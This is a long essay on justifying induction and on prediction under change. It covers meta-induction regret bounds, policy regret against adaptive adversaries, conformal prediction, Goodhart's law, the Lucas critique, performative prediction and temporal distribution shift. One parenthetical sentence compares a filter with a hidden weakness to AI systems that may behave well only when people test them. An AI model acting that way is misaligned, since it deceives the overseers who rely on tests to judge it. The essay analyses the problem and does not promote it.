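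But a sequence can have no limit and still be easy to predict. One example starts with one 0, then two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The share of 1s swings between about a third and two thirds forever. Anyone who notices the doubling can predict every digit, while someone who always guesses the more common digit so far gets roughly the first third of each new block wrong. The argument also supports too many rules, because someone could guess wildly for a million cases, then adopt the straight rule, and still reach the same limit.

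Reichenbach replied that if a rival method, even clairvoyance, had a high success rate, a person using induction could notice this and expect it to continue. Reichenbach never worked out how induction about events and induction about methods fit together. Gerhard Schurz did so by separating the two. He uses the term *meta-induction* for choosing or weighting prediction methods by their past success.

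### The prediction game

Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, describes a game between a forecaster, the meta-inductivist, and a pool of $m$ methods. Each round has three steps:

1. Every method in the pool predicts the next event with a number between 0 and 1.
2. The meta-inductivist looks at these predictions and makes one of her own.
3. The event happens, and each prediction scores 1 minus its distance from the event's value.

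For a yes-or-no event such as rain, the value is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so a prediction of 0.8 scores 0.8 on a wet day and 0.2 on a dry one. The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of the methods' predictions. After $n$ rounds, the weight of method $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i = e^{\eta S_i}, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{n+1}},$$

where $S_i$ is the method's total score. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.136. A method that is 5 points ahead of another then has about twice its weight, and one that is 50 points ahead has about 880 times its weight.

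The meta-inductivist's *regret* is how far her score falls short of the score of the best method in the pool. Schurz uses a theorem from machine learning to show that her regret per round is never more than

$$1.77\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

(Spelda and Stritecky round the constant up to 1.78.) For ten methods, the bound is about 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. For a thousand methods, it is still only 0.047 after 10,000 rounds, so including strange methods in case one of them works raises the bound only a little.

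The bound holds for every possible sequence of events. It is easiest to see why with a different scoring rule, which Sterkenburg also discusses. Suppose that each method gives probabilities and pays a penalty of $-\ln p$ when an event happens to which it gave probability $p$. The meta-inductivist starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayes's rule. The probability she has given to the whole observed sequence is then the average of the probabilities the methods gave to it:

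$$P_{\text{MI}} = \frac{P_1 + \dots + P_m}{m} \;\geq\; \frac{P_{\text{best}}}{m}.$$

Taking $-\ln$ of both sides shows that her total penalty exceeds the best method's by at most $\ln m$. For ten methods that is about 2.3, regardless of the number of rounds. The proof uses only the fact that a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as any one of them, so the bound holds wherever the events come from. The bound for the original scoring rule is equally general but takes longer to prove.

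To match the best method, the meta-inductivist must be able to average the methods' predictions. Suppose that the pool contains only "always 1" and "always 0", and she has to answer 1 or 0. An opponent who can anticipate her answer can make her wrong in every round, although one of the two methods must be right at least half the time. If she may answer 0.5, she loses half a point per round instead of a full point.

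A company with several e-mail filters must either deliver a message or block it. It could decide by tossing a suitably weighted coin, but the guarantee then holds only on average, and only if attackers can't foresee the toss. Sterkenburg reports that Schurz prefers a group of forecasters who split between yes and no roughly in proportion to the weights. Their average score comes close to the bound, but any one of them may do much worse.

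### When the best method changes

The weights depend on total scores, so old successes count as much as recent ones. Suppose method A averages 0.95 and method B 0.90 for 10,000 rounds, and then conditions change and their averages swap. B needs another 10,000 rounds to catch up. Until then the meta-inductivist mostly follows A, and she averages about 0.925 over the whole period. Her regret is small because A and B also average 0.925, but someone who had switched at the right time would have averaged 0.95.

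In 1998 the computer scientists Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth showed how to do nearly as well as a forecaster who switches between methods. After each round, their algorithm takes a small fraction of every method's weight and shares it among the others. This keeps any method's weight from falling so low that it would need thousands of rounds to recover.

We can estimate how much allowing switches weakens the guarantee by treating every possible schedule of switches as a separate method. With ten methods and five switches in 10,000 rounds, there are about $5 \times 10^{23}$ schedules. Substituting that number for $m$ in the bound gives 0.13, compared with 0.027 for the best single method. Herbster and Warmuth's procedure comes close to the 0.13 guarantee while tracking only ten weights.

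If there are still only five switches after 100,000 rounds, the bound falls to 0.046. But if the best method changes every hundred rounds on average, the bound never falls below about 0.49, however long the game lasts. Even if the best schedule predicted perfectly, a bound of 0.49 would guarantee a score of only 0.51, hardly better than answering 0.5 every time. The approach needs no assumption about how the world changes, but its guarantee is useful only when the best method changes rarely.

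In 2016, Schurz and Paul Thorn recommended that someone who has good reason to expect particular conditions, and knows which method suits them, add that method to the pool instead of relying on it alone. Keeping the other methods protects against being wrong about the conditions, and going from ten methods to eleven raises the bound after 10,000 rounds only from 0.0269 to 0.0274.

### Putnam's opponent

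In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no method a computer can run will eventually learn every pattern a computer can produce. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a short version of the proof. An opponent runs the same program as the forecaster and, in each round, produces whichever of two outcomes the program gives a probability of one half or less. The forecaster therefore never learns the sequence, although some other program predicts it perfectly, because the opponent is also following a program.

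Laplace's rule of succession shows how simple such a sequence can be. Before any events, the rule gives 0 and 1 equal probability, and the opponent picks 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of only one third, so he picks 1. That makes the counts equal again, so he goes back to 0, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. This pattern is easy to predict, but Laplace's rule never does better on it than a coin toss.

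A meta-inductivist with "alternate between 0 and 1" in her pool would soon learn to follow it. The opponent could respond by running her whole procedure, including the weights, and always doing the opposite of what it predicts, so that she scores at most 0.5 per round. The regret bound implies that none of her ten methods could then have averaged more than 0.527 after 10,000 rounds. The opponent can therefore defeat her only by defeating every method in her pool, which doesn't include the program that predicts his choices perfectly.

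The forecaster can't avoid this problem by adding every computable method to the pool. Sterkenburg explains that a weighted average of all of them would not be computable, because if it were, the opponent could apply the same trick to it. Schurz's guarantee covers only methods whose predictions and past results she can obtain.

### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s, seem to threaten even this modest guarantee. People often take them to show that all learning methods are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with three bowls of oatmeal, eaten on successive days. Each morning someone predicts whether that day's bowl will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for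 predicting. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If all eight histories are equally probable, every rule has an expected error rate of one half.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that assuming all histories are equally probable amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. After two tasty bowls of oatmeal, the third is still as likely to be tasty as not. Someone who assigns probabilities this way treats the bowls as fair coin tosses, so no rule helps predict the next one.

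The theorems don't contradict Schurz's bound. Over all possible histories, the meta-inductivist also averages one half. She does much better than a bad method in some histories and slightly worse in many others, and the differences cancel if every history counts equally. Someone who has no reason to count them equally can still prefer her method, because it limits how far she can fall behind the best available method.

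Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no method can learn from data alone in every situation, because each one favours some patterns over others. They point out that many standard learning algorithms take a model as an input along with the data, and that we can justify such an algorithm relative to the model. We still have to justify the model itself, perhaps with the kind of local facts Norton describes.

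### Opponents who react to earlier choices

Regret compares a forecaster's results with what another method would have scored on the same events. This makes sense for comets, whose paths don't depend on anyone's forecast. The comparison is much less informative if an opponent reacts to the forecaster, because another choice would have led to different events. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation in that case.

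Suppose a company can use filter A or filter B each day. If it uses A on the first day, the attackers work hard enough from then on to get past either filter. If it uses B, they lose interest and never return. A company that starts with A has an ordinary regret of zero, because both filters fail every day and switching later would not have helped. But if it had used B from the beginning, it would have had no losses.

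Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore define *policy regret*, which compares the forecaster's actual loss with what it would have lost by using another option throughout, given how the opponent would have reacted. They prove that no way of choosing can keep policy regret per round close to zero against every opponent. The proof works like the filter example. Under any procedure, the company makes some first choice with a probability $p$ above zero, and an opponent might punish that choice forever. Over $T$ rounds, the company's expected policy regret is then about $pT$. If it chose its first filter by tossing a coin, it would lose half a point per round on average, however long the game lasted.

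Ordinary regret can reward bad behaviour. A forecaster who repeatedly provokes an opponent into making every option fail will have very little regret. Arora and colleagues write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

They also give a remedy for opponents who react only to a limited number of recent choices. The company should keep each filter for longer than the attackers' memory, then judge it by its average result. That average will mostly reflect how attackers respond to the current filter rather than the previous one. However, the company learns more slowly this way. When a method's ordinary regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, policy regret under this scheme grows as $T^{2/3}$. Leaving out constants, regret after 10,000 rounds is 464 instead of 100. The regret per round still shrinks towards zero, but only if the attackers' memory is in fact limited.

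### A guaranteed average

*Conformal prediction* turns any model's forecasts into ranges. For a 90 per cent range, the forecaster looks at the model's past errors and makes the range just wide enough to have covered 90 per cent of them. If past and future cases are exchangeable, the next outcome has about a 90 per cent chance of falling inside its range.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability. They adjust the range after each case with the rule

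$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the miss rate the forecaster wants, and $\alpha_t$ is the miss rate she uses to set the current range. The error $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't. Gibbs and Candès set the step size $\gamma$ to 0.005 in their experiments. With that step size and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next range. Each hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, which narrows the next range, so nine hits cancel one miss.

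If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so the next outcome can't be a miss and $\alpha_t$ has to rise. If it goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss and $\alpha_t$ has to fall. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the adjustments over $T$ cases gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \leq \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

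With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 10,000 cases, the miss rate must be between 8.2 and 11.8 per cent, no matter what happened.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting how much share prices would vary from day to day. They tried 12 stocks and show detailed results for four on which ordinary conformal ranges clearly failed. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the ordinary ranges missed far too often during the financial crisis of 2008. With the adaptive method, the hit rate over any period of about two years differed from 90 per cent by no more than would be expected by chance.

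This result is good for someone who cares about the average, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it applies only on average over the whole stream of cases. A weather forecaster could meet it without knowing anything about the weather. On nine days out of ten she could forecast a temperature between absolute zero and infinity, and on the tenth she could give an empty range. She would be right exactly 90 per cent of the time, but her forecasts would tell nobody how warm or cold any day would be.

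The adaptive method is much more sensible than that, but its guarantee doesn't cover any particular case. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.1 when conditions suddenly change, the method can miss 23 times in a row before its range expands to include everything. Someone who relied on it for the first time on the day of the change would not benefit from the earlier accurate ranges or the later wide ones.

### Does this justify induction?

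Schurz argues that his theorem answers Hume in two steps. First, mathematics shows that meta-induction is optimal, meaning that its regret per round approaches zero whatever happens. Second, experience shows that ordinary induction, including science, has so far done better than alternatives such as clairvoyance. Meta-induction therefore favours ordinary induction, and Schurz thinks we are justified in continuing to use it. He says the argument isn't circular, because the first step doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past.

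Sterkenburg thinks this argument accomplishes a lot, with two qualifications. First, if many rival methods together have more weight than science, the weighted average may contradict the scientific prediction even though science has the best record. To rule this out, science would need to have outperformed its rivals by enough to have nearly all the weight. Second, even then, the argument supports following science only for now, since another method may overtake it later.

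Schurz replies that "for now" is no defect, because our confidence in any scientific theory depends on present evidence and may change. He takes more seriously the worry that his game covers only the next event, and answers it by playing many games with the same methods, including some that require predicting events much further ahead. We can test the methods on past events such as ice ages, as long as nobody used those events to design the methods. If the weighted average is roughly exchangeable in all these games, he argues, we are justified in believing that stable probabilities govern the events themselves. He limits this conclusion to periods over which people can check such predictions, and says that laws meant to hold forever need a different kind of argument.

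This reply makes good use of old data, but it doesn't remove Leibniz's worry about new diseases. A method that would have predicted the last ten ice ages can cope with the kinds of change that occurred between them, but it hasn't been tested on a kind that has never occurred.

Henderson doubts that ordinary induction becomes justified just because its predictions currently agree with those of meta-induction. Deciding by coin toss would not be justified even if the toss happened to agree with careful scientific reasoning. Agreement could transfer the justification if both methods worked for the same reason, but they don't. Meta-induction works by drawing on whichever methods succeed, whereas ordinary induction works, when it does, because the world is regular in certain ways. This is a serious objection to Schurz's answer to Hume, but it matters less to someone who only wants a forecast, because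 that person can use the weighted average itself without separately justifying the methods in the pool.

Bakshi, in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, asks how we know which methods in the pool count as induction. Schurz and Thorn had suggested using Norton's theory to identify them. Bakshi replies that Norton's theory and meta-induction can give different verdicts. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride forms the same kind of crystals as barium chloride. Under Norton's theory, the inference was good because a known fact about crystals supported it. Meta-induction would not have favoured the inference, because it did not yet have a superior record.

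Bakshi's other problem is that someone could add a method to the pool that has always agreed with ordinary induction but will disagree from tomorrow. For example, a method that expects emeralds to be "grue" predicts green ones until then and blue ones afterwards. Its record is identical to ordinary induction's, so the meta-inductivist gives both methods the same weight. If they are the only two in the pool, then after 1,000 green emeralds the meta-inductivist gives a probability of one half that the next one is green. Schurz would exclude such methods because they are needlessly complex. Bakshi objects that preferring simple methods is itself an assumption about the world, which Schurz's argument was supposed to avoid.

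The regret bound holds despite this objection, because the meta-inductivist learns which method is right once the two disagree. But the longer they have agreed, the longer this takes. After 1,000 rounds of agreement, the better method must be right about 31 times while the other is wrong before it has ten times the other's weight. After 10,000 rounds, it must be right about 98 times. Such rivals can also be more realistic than grue. The program that used two-digit years had the same record up to the end of 1999 as a corrected version would have had, so meta-induction would have favoured the corrected version only after the original had begun to fail.

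### Best available and good enough

Spelda and Stritecky recommend judging trained models by optimality when people can't justify calling the models reliable, for example when adversaries supply the data. This gives people a defensible way to choose between models, but not a way to decide whether to use any of them.

Suppose the company with the e-mail filter has ten filters, and all of them begin to miss 40 per cent of attacks. If the company uses meta-induction, it is guaranteed to do about as well in the long run as the best of the ten, which means it will still miss about 40 per cent. Schurz accepts that an optimal method may be only slightly better than guessing. In that case, he says, a rational person will still use it but will suspend judgement about whether its predictions are true.

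The company can get an absolute guarantee only if at least one option in the pool already has one. For example, a trained employee might open every message on an isolated computer built so that an attack can't spread from it. Adding this option to the pool would limit the company's losses even if every filter failed, but the company would have to establish separately that the computer's design contains attacks. Reichenbach's patient similarly has good reason to have the operation, since nothing else could save him, but he should also prepare for the possibility that it fails.

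## The view that a record loses its value when others respond to it

The company with the e-mail filter knows that 10,000 attacks have failed, but not whether anyone capable of getting past the filter has tried yet. An opponent who learns can choose when to make a serious attempt, so the filter's earlier successes may be weak evidence that it will stop that attempt, and sometimes they are even a warning.

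### An attacker who waits

Suppose the company considers three hypotheses: the filter is sound, it misses 1 per cent of attacks at random, or it has a weakness known only to an attacker who is waiting for a valuable target. The attacker has a reason to wait, because using the weakness would give the filter's maker a chance to find and fix it.

| Hypothesis | Belief before the record | Chance of 10,000 successes | Belief after the record |
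|---|---|---|---|
| The filter is sound | 60% | 1 | 86% |
| It misses 1% at random | 30% | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ | practically 0% |
| It fails only against the waiting attacker | 10% | 1 | 14% |

The record all but rules out random failure. The other two hypotheses both predicted 10,000 successes, so the odds between them are still six to one. Nearly all of the change in the probabilities came from the first 1,000 successes.

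The company can now be practically certain that the filter will stop the next ordinary attack. But it should be less confident that the filter would stop the waiting attacker, if there is one, from taking the company's largest payment. Before the record, it would have put that chance at 90 per cent. It should now put it at 86 per cent, because the successes ruled out the possibility that the filter was a mediocre one that would probably have stopped him.

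A winning streak can itself be evidence of danger. A pool hustler loses on purpose until the stakes go up. A player has a 1 in 32 chance of winning five games in a row against an evenly matched stranger, but is certain to win them against a hustler who is losing on purpose. After such a streak, a player who previously thought that 2 per cent of strangers were hustlers should put the chance that this one is a hustler at about 40 per cent.

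To tell a sound filter from one with a hidden weakness, the company needs a test on which the two would behave differently. It could pay skilled testers to attack a valuable target. If they would find an existing weakness half the time, and they fail, the odds that the filter is sound double to twelve to one. That single test achieves something that the 10,000 successes could not, although it depends on the testers being as good as the attacker. (AI systems that may behave well only when people test them raise the same problem.)

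### Success raises the prize

People rely more on a system that has worked, and their reliance can make it worth attacking. Let $c$ be the cost of looking for a weakness, $s$ the chance of finding one, $g$ the gain from each company that uses the filter, and $N$ the number of companies. A simple attacker invests when

$$sgN > c.$$

Suppose the search costs 100,000 dollars and succeeds half the time, and each company is worth 500 dollars to the attacker. He invests only if more than 400 companies use the filter. While it has 100 customers, nobody looks for the weakness, so the record stays clean and attracts more customers. The thousandth customer relies on evidence from a period when a serious attack would have lost money.

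Customers can reduce the incentive to attack a filter. If 1,000 companies divide evenly among four filters with unrelated weaknesses, each filter protects only 250, and attacking any one is unprofitable. Confirming large payments by telephone would reduce what an attacker gains from each company. A buyer can also ask how much anyone stood to gain from beating the filter during the years its record covers.

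### Holmes and Moriarty

The Austrian-trained economist Oskar Morgenstern raised a similar problem for economic forecasts in his 1928 thesis. He argued that accurate forecasts are generally impossible because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it false (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). He illustrated this with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story.

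Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, hoping to escape to the continent, and his enemy Moriarty is following him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If both men get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes. Holmes wants to predict Moriarty's choice and get off at the other station, but Moriarty can predict that reasoning, Holmes can allow for Moriarty's prediction, and so on without end.

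Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the problem in 1944, in the book that founded game theory. Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) describes how they set out the results from Moriarty's side:

| | Holmes gets off at Canterbury | Holmes goes on to Dover |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Canterbury | 100 | −50 |
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 0 | 100 |

Holmes should choose at random, with a 60 per cent chance of getting off at Canterbury. Moriarty's average payoff is then 40 whichever station he picks. Moriarty should also choose at random, with a 60 per cent chance of going to Dover. If both do this, Holmes has a 48 per cent chance of dying.

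If Holmes had made this journey many times and always got off at Canterbury, Moriarty would know from his record exactly where to wait. If Holmes chooses at random each time, Moriarty can study a thousand earlier journeys, or even learn the probabilities from Holmes himself, and still average no more than 40. The record would then be a good guide to how often Holmes gets off at Canterbury, but it would not help anyone catch him.

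### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose, from several measures of the money supply, the one with the most stable past relationship to national income. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that by 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures chosen as targets. He remarked at a conference that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

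Goodhart meant this as a half-joking remark based on limited observation. Part of the pattern could be luck. A bank that picks the measure with the best record will often pick one that has been lucky, and that measure will then do worse even if nobody responds to the target. Luck can explain why the chosen measures lost the most reliability, but not why they would end up less reliable than the ones the banks didn't choose.

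Goodhart's explanation is that people change their behaviour when someone tries to control them. He adds that the authorities may change theirs too, to show that they have met their targets. For example, a head teacher who promises higher exam results may enter fewer weak pupils, so the results go up without the pupils learning any more.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic models was more systematic. The large economic models of his day had the form

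$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is government policy, $\varepsilon$ is chance, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists changed $x$ and kept $\theta$ the same. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that $\theta$ describes how people behave, and that people's behaviour depends on the policies they expect.

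One of his examples concerns inflation. A seller who sees the price of her goods rise can't tell at first whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising. She makes more only to the extent that she thinks demand has grown. Across the economy, this gives

$$\text{output} - \text{trend} = \theta\beta\,(\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation}), \qquad \theta = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

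Here $\beta$ measures how strongly sellers respond, $\tau^2$ how much prices vary between markets, and $\sigma^2$ how much the general price level varies unexpectedly.

Suppose $\theta\beta$ is 0.5 and people are used to 2 per cent inflation. In years when inflation happens to reach 4 per cent, output is 1 per cent above trend. A government that looked only at the record might aim for 4 per cent every year to get the extra output. But once people expect 4 per cent, the extra output disappears. If the policy also made general prices more erratic, $\theta$ would fall. For instance, if $\sigma^2$ started equal to $\tau^2$ and then tripled, $\theta$ would fall from a half to a quarter.

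Lucas accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasts. Forecasters discounted old evidence by largely ignoring data from before 1947 and correcting their equations for recent errors. This worked as long as people's behaviour changed slowly, but that success was no evidence about the effects of an untried policy. Behaviour can also change at once. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people who know it is temporary cut their spending very little, so they immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

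Economists often illustrate the critique with Fort Knox, where the United States keeps much of its gold. How It Works' *Has anyone ever broken into Fort Knox?* reports that nobody has attempted a robbery since the vault opened in 1935. The guards are a large part of the reason that nobody tries, but a statistician who knew only that there had never been a robbery, however much the government spent on guards, might conclude that they were a waste of money. The record supports keeping the present security, but not removing it. It also doesn't show that the vault would withstand an attack, since nobody has attacked it.

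Lucas's remedy was for governments to follow fixed rules that people understand. Policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond, he wrote, "must take the latter into their confidence". Economists with data from periods with different rules could then estimate how $\theta$ varies with the rule and predict the effects of a new one. This method works best when people have no reason to mislead the forecaster, which is true of many taxpayers but not of someone who has found a weakness in an e-mail filter and is waiting to exploit it.

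A forecaster who knows what it costs people to respond can sometimes allow for their responses without anyone's cooperation. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, consider models trained on honest data and then used on people who can manipulate their own data at a known cost. They evaluate each possible model on the training data as it would look if people had responded to that model.

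In a simple case, a lender adds $b$ points to a loan applicant's score for each unit of some quantity, and faking $m$ units is as bad for the applicant as losing $\tfrac{1}{2}km^2$ points. Faking adds $bm$ points to his score, so he does best with $m = b/k$. If $b$ is 2 and $k$ is 4 for everyone, each applicant fakes half a unit and gains one point, and the lender can correct for this by subtracting one point from every score. If $k$ varies among applicants, they fake different amounts, so no single subtraction is right for all of them.

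### Forecasts that change their own results

A prediction can also affect its outcome when nobody is trying to defeat it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions *performative* and give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to retrain the model repeatedly on the new data that follow each use. Perdomo and colleagues ask when this process leads to a *performatively stable* model, which would stay the same if retrained on the data that result from its use.

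Suppose a road has a 20-minute delay when no delay is forecast, and each minute of forecast delay keeps enough drivers away to reduce the real delay by $b$ minutes. Every day, the forecaster predicts the delay she saw the day before. If $b$ is 0.5, her forecasts run 0, 20, 10, 15, 12.5 and settle at about 13.3, where they match the real delay. If $b$ is 1, they alternate between 0 and 20 forever. A forecast of 10 would have been correct every day, but she never makes it because she only repeats the previous day's delay.

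Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining settles at a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ now measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ describe the curvature and smoothness of the penalty for errors. For the road, with squared errors, the condition is that $b$ must be less than 1. When the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

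In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) shows that retraining can settle even when the response is strong, provided that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. His example is a video platform that shows people more of the videos it expects them to watch for longest. If people would watch a video for 4 minutes because of its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds another 1.5, then predictions that start at 0 rise to 4, 10, 19 and 32.5 minutes and keep growing. A penalty on large predictions can halve each new one, and they then settle at 8 minutes.

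But a prediction of 8 minutes leads people to watch for 16, so the settled prediction is badly wrong. It is still useful for ranking, because the prediction for a video of half the quality would settle at 4. The ranking can also fail if promotion works better for some videos than others. Suppose one video's quality is worth 2 minutes and it gains 1.5 minutes of watching per predicted minute, while another's is worth 4 minutes and it gains only 0.5. With the same penalty, their predictions settle at 4 and about 2.7, so the worse video ranks higher.

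Morgenstern was too pessimistic about whether correct public forecasts are possible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a correct forecast exists if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, as it does in the road example. Perdomo shows how to find calibrated forecasts even when the outcome changes abruptly, where calibrated means that events given a probability of 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time. The method sometimes has to choose between nearby forecasts at random, as Holmes does between stations.

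Perdomo also shows that calibration can be worth very little. Suppose depositors trust a forecaster so completely that a bank fails with whatever probability she announces. Every forecast is then calibrated. If she always says 50 per cent, half the banks fail and her average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. If she always says 0 per cent, no bank fails and she is right every time. An observer could not tell from a long calibrated record that she was causing the failures.

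These results apply better to crowds than to attackers. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model twice produces the same data, but an attacker may know more the second time. Hardt allows the response to change over time, but if it keeps changing arbitrarily, there may be no stable point. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that work on performative prediction generally assumes smooth responses instead of modelling what people want. The attacker who ignores a filter with 400 customers but invests when it gains one more does not respond smoothly. A formal result also shows that no way of choosing can keep policy regret low against all opponents who remember.

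### Will induction get weaker everywhere?

Ćirković and Walker forecast that the universe will become less predictable. They argue that intelligent action will be able to affect more of the universe as technology advances, and that the parts it can affect are less predictable than the rest. They call this argument the *pessimistic meta-induction*.

Ćirković and Walker illustrate the first premise with Halley's Comet. Nobody could have changed its path when it returned in 1910, but by 1986 at least two countries might have been able to knock it slightly off course with missiles. They imagine a Society for Thwarting Astronomical Predictions that sends a rocket to spoil the forecast of the comet's return in 2061.

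Proponents of this view support the second premise with the record of the social sciences, which have predicted far less than physics or astronomy. Climate forecasts for 2100 are another example, because their differences come more from assumptions about future policy and technology than from disagreements about physics.

An obvious objection is that the argument is itself an induction, so if it is right, we have less reason to trust it. Ćirković and Walker reply that it is a prediction about predictions, and a very imprecise one. A weather forecaster can predict without contradiction that the weather will become harder to forecast. This answers the charge of contradiction, but the second premise still depends on the social sciences remaining bad at prediction. They admit that their argument would fail if those sciences became much better at it. They think this unlikely, because society depends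 on new technology and nobody can predict inventions in detail.

They also expect natural science to keep improving at predicting things that people can't touch, but say that there will be fewer such things.

A more serious problem for the second premise is that people often use control to make things more predictable, as with the dam that evens out a river's flow. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through weather that nobody could forecast a month ahead, and a timetable lets a passenger know that a train should leave at 8.15 next Tuesday. Ćirković and Walker come closest to answering this when they concede that society would become predictable if a government managed to forbid all change, which they consider extremely unlikely. But someone who wants a steady room temperature and has the means to maintain it can do so without a ban on change.

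The climate example doesn't support this view, because global warming is a side effect of burning fuel, not an attempt to reach a chosen temperature. The view's premise covers both side effects and deliberate control, although the two can have opposite effects on predictability.

Whether control makes something less predictable depends partly on how predictable it was before. Astronomers could already forecast the comet's path accurately, so human interference could hardly improve the forecast and might ruin it. Room temperature was much harder to forecast, and thermostats made it easier. It also matters whether the people in control agree. If two members of a household keep changing the thermostat to thwart each other, the temperature may be harder to predict than it was before they had a thermostat.

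## Do records or causal methods carry over better? Trained models under ordinary change

Much of the change that trained models encounter involves no opponent, as when hospitals adopt new treatments, fashions change, or newspapers write about new people. Two of the views described so far lead to different predictions about such change. If old evidence only needs discounting, a model should stay accurate as long as someone keeps retraining it on recent data. If only knowledge of causes carries over, only models built on causes that stay the same should stay accurate. Researchers have tested both ideas by training models on one period or place and measuring their accuracy in another.

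### What a test score counts

Spelda and Stritecky's warning about test scores, mentioned earlier, depends on separating two inferences. The model infers from the cases it was trained on to new cases, while people infer from the environment where they tested the model to the one where they will use it.

A test on held-back data measures only how well a model works under the conditions that produced the data. Suppose a model makes correct predictions for 9,000 of 10,000 patients whose records were held back from training, all from the hospital that supplied the training data. This is ample evidence about how it will do with more patients at that hospital under the same conditions. It is no evidence that other hospitals are similar, because none were tested, and testing another 10,000 patients at the first hospital would not change that. Testing a hundred patients at each of twenty other hospitals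 would provide some evidence.

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error across all its training data, so the model uses any pattern that reduces that error. Spelda and Stritecky think this supports at most a prediction about the next environment, if nothing has changed. An alternative from 2019, *invariant risk minimisation*, looks for patterns that work in every training environment. It can support a broader claim about unseen environments, but only if they vary within the range of those already seen. Spelda and Stritecky add that calling a pattern causal does not remove this condition, since Hume's doubt about induction applies to causes too.

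### Models tested on later years

A model that estimated flu cases from internet searches was very accurate in 2008, but by 2013 it was predicting twice the actual number. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) cite this failure and an earlier finding that language models get steadily worse at predicting text written after their training data ends. They measured the effect of time on six tasks. One model learned to tell boys from girls in American school yearbook photographs taken before 1970 and was tested on later ones. Two hospital models learned from patients admitted between 2008 and 2013 and were tested on patients admitted afterwards.

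The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for deaths in hospital, where it gives the per cent chance that the model ranks a patient who died as more at risk than one who survived. Guessing would score 50 on that measure.

| Task | Ordinary training, same years | Ordinary training, later years | Favouring recent data, later years | Invariant risk minimisation, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
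| Sex, from yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| Land use, from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 45.0 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 56.5 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 | 76.2 |
| News category, from headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 70.2 |
| Subject of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 | 35.8 |

With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 4 to 18.5 points, and by about 11.5 on average. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20 per cent, which is more than these figures support. The results show that a model can lose a lot of accuracy even when nobody is trying to defeat it. But Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy fell substantially, so the average does not show how quickly models usually decline.

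The fourth column shows results for a form of discounting, in which models learned from each period in turn, so the latest training years influenced them most. They did better than ordinarily trained models on three tasks and worse on the other three. The largest gain was on research papers, whose vocabulary moves between fields. For instance, "neural network attack" was once a computer security phrase and later became common in machine learning. The largest losses were on satellite images and hospital deaths, where the older data were evidently still useful.

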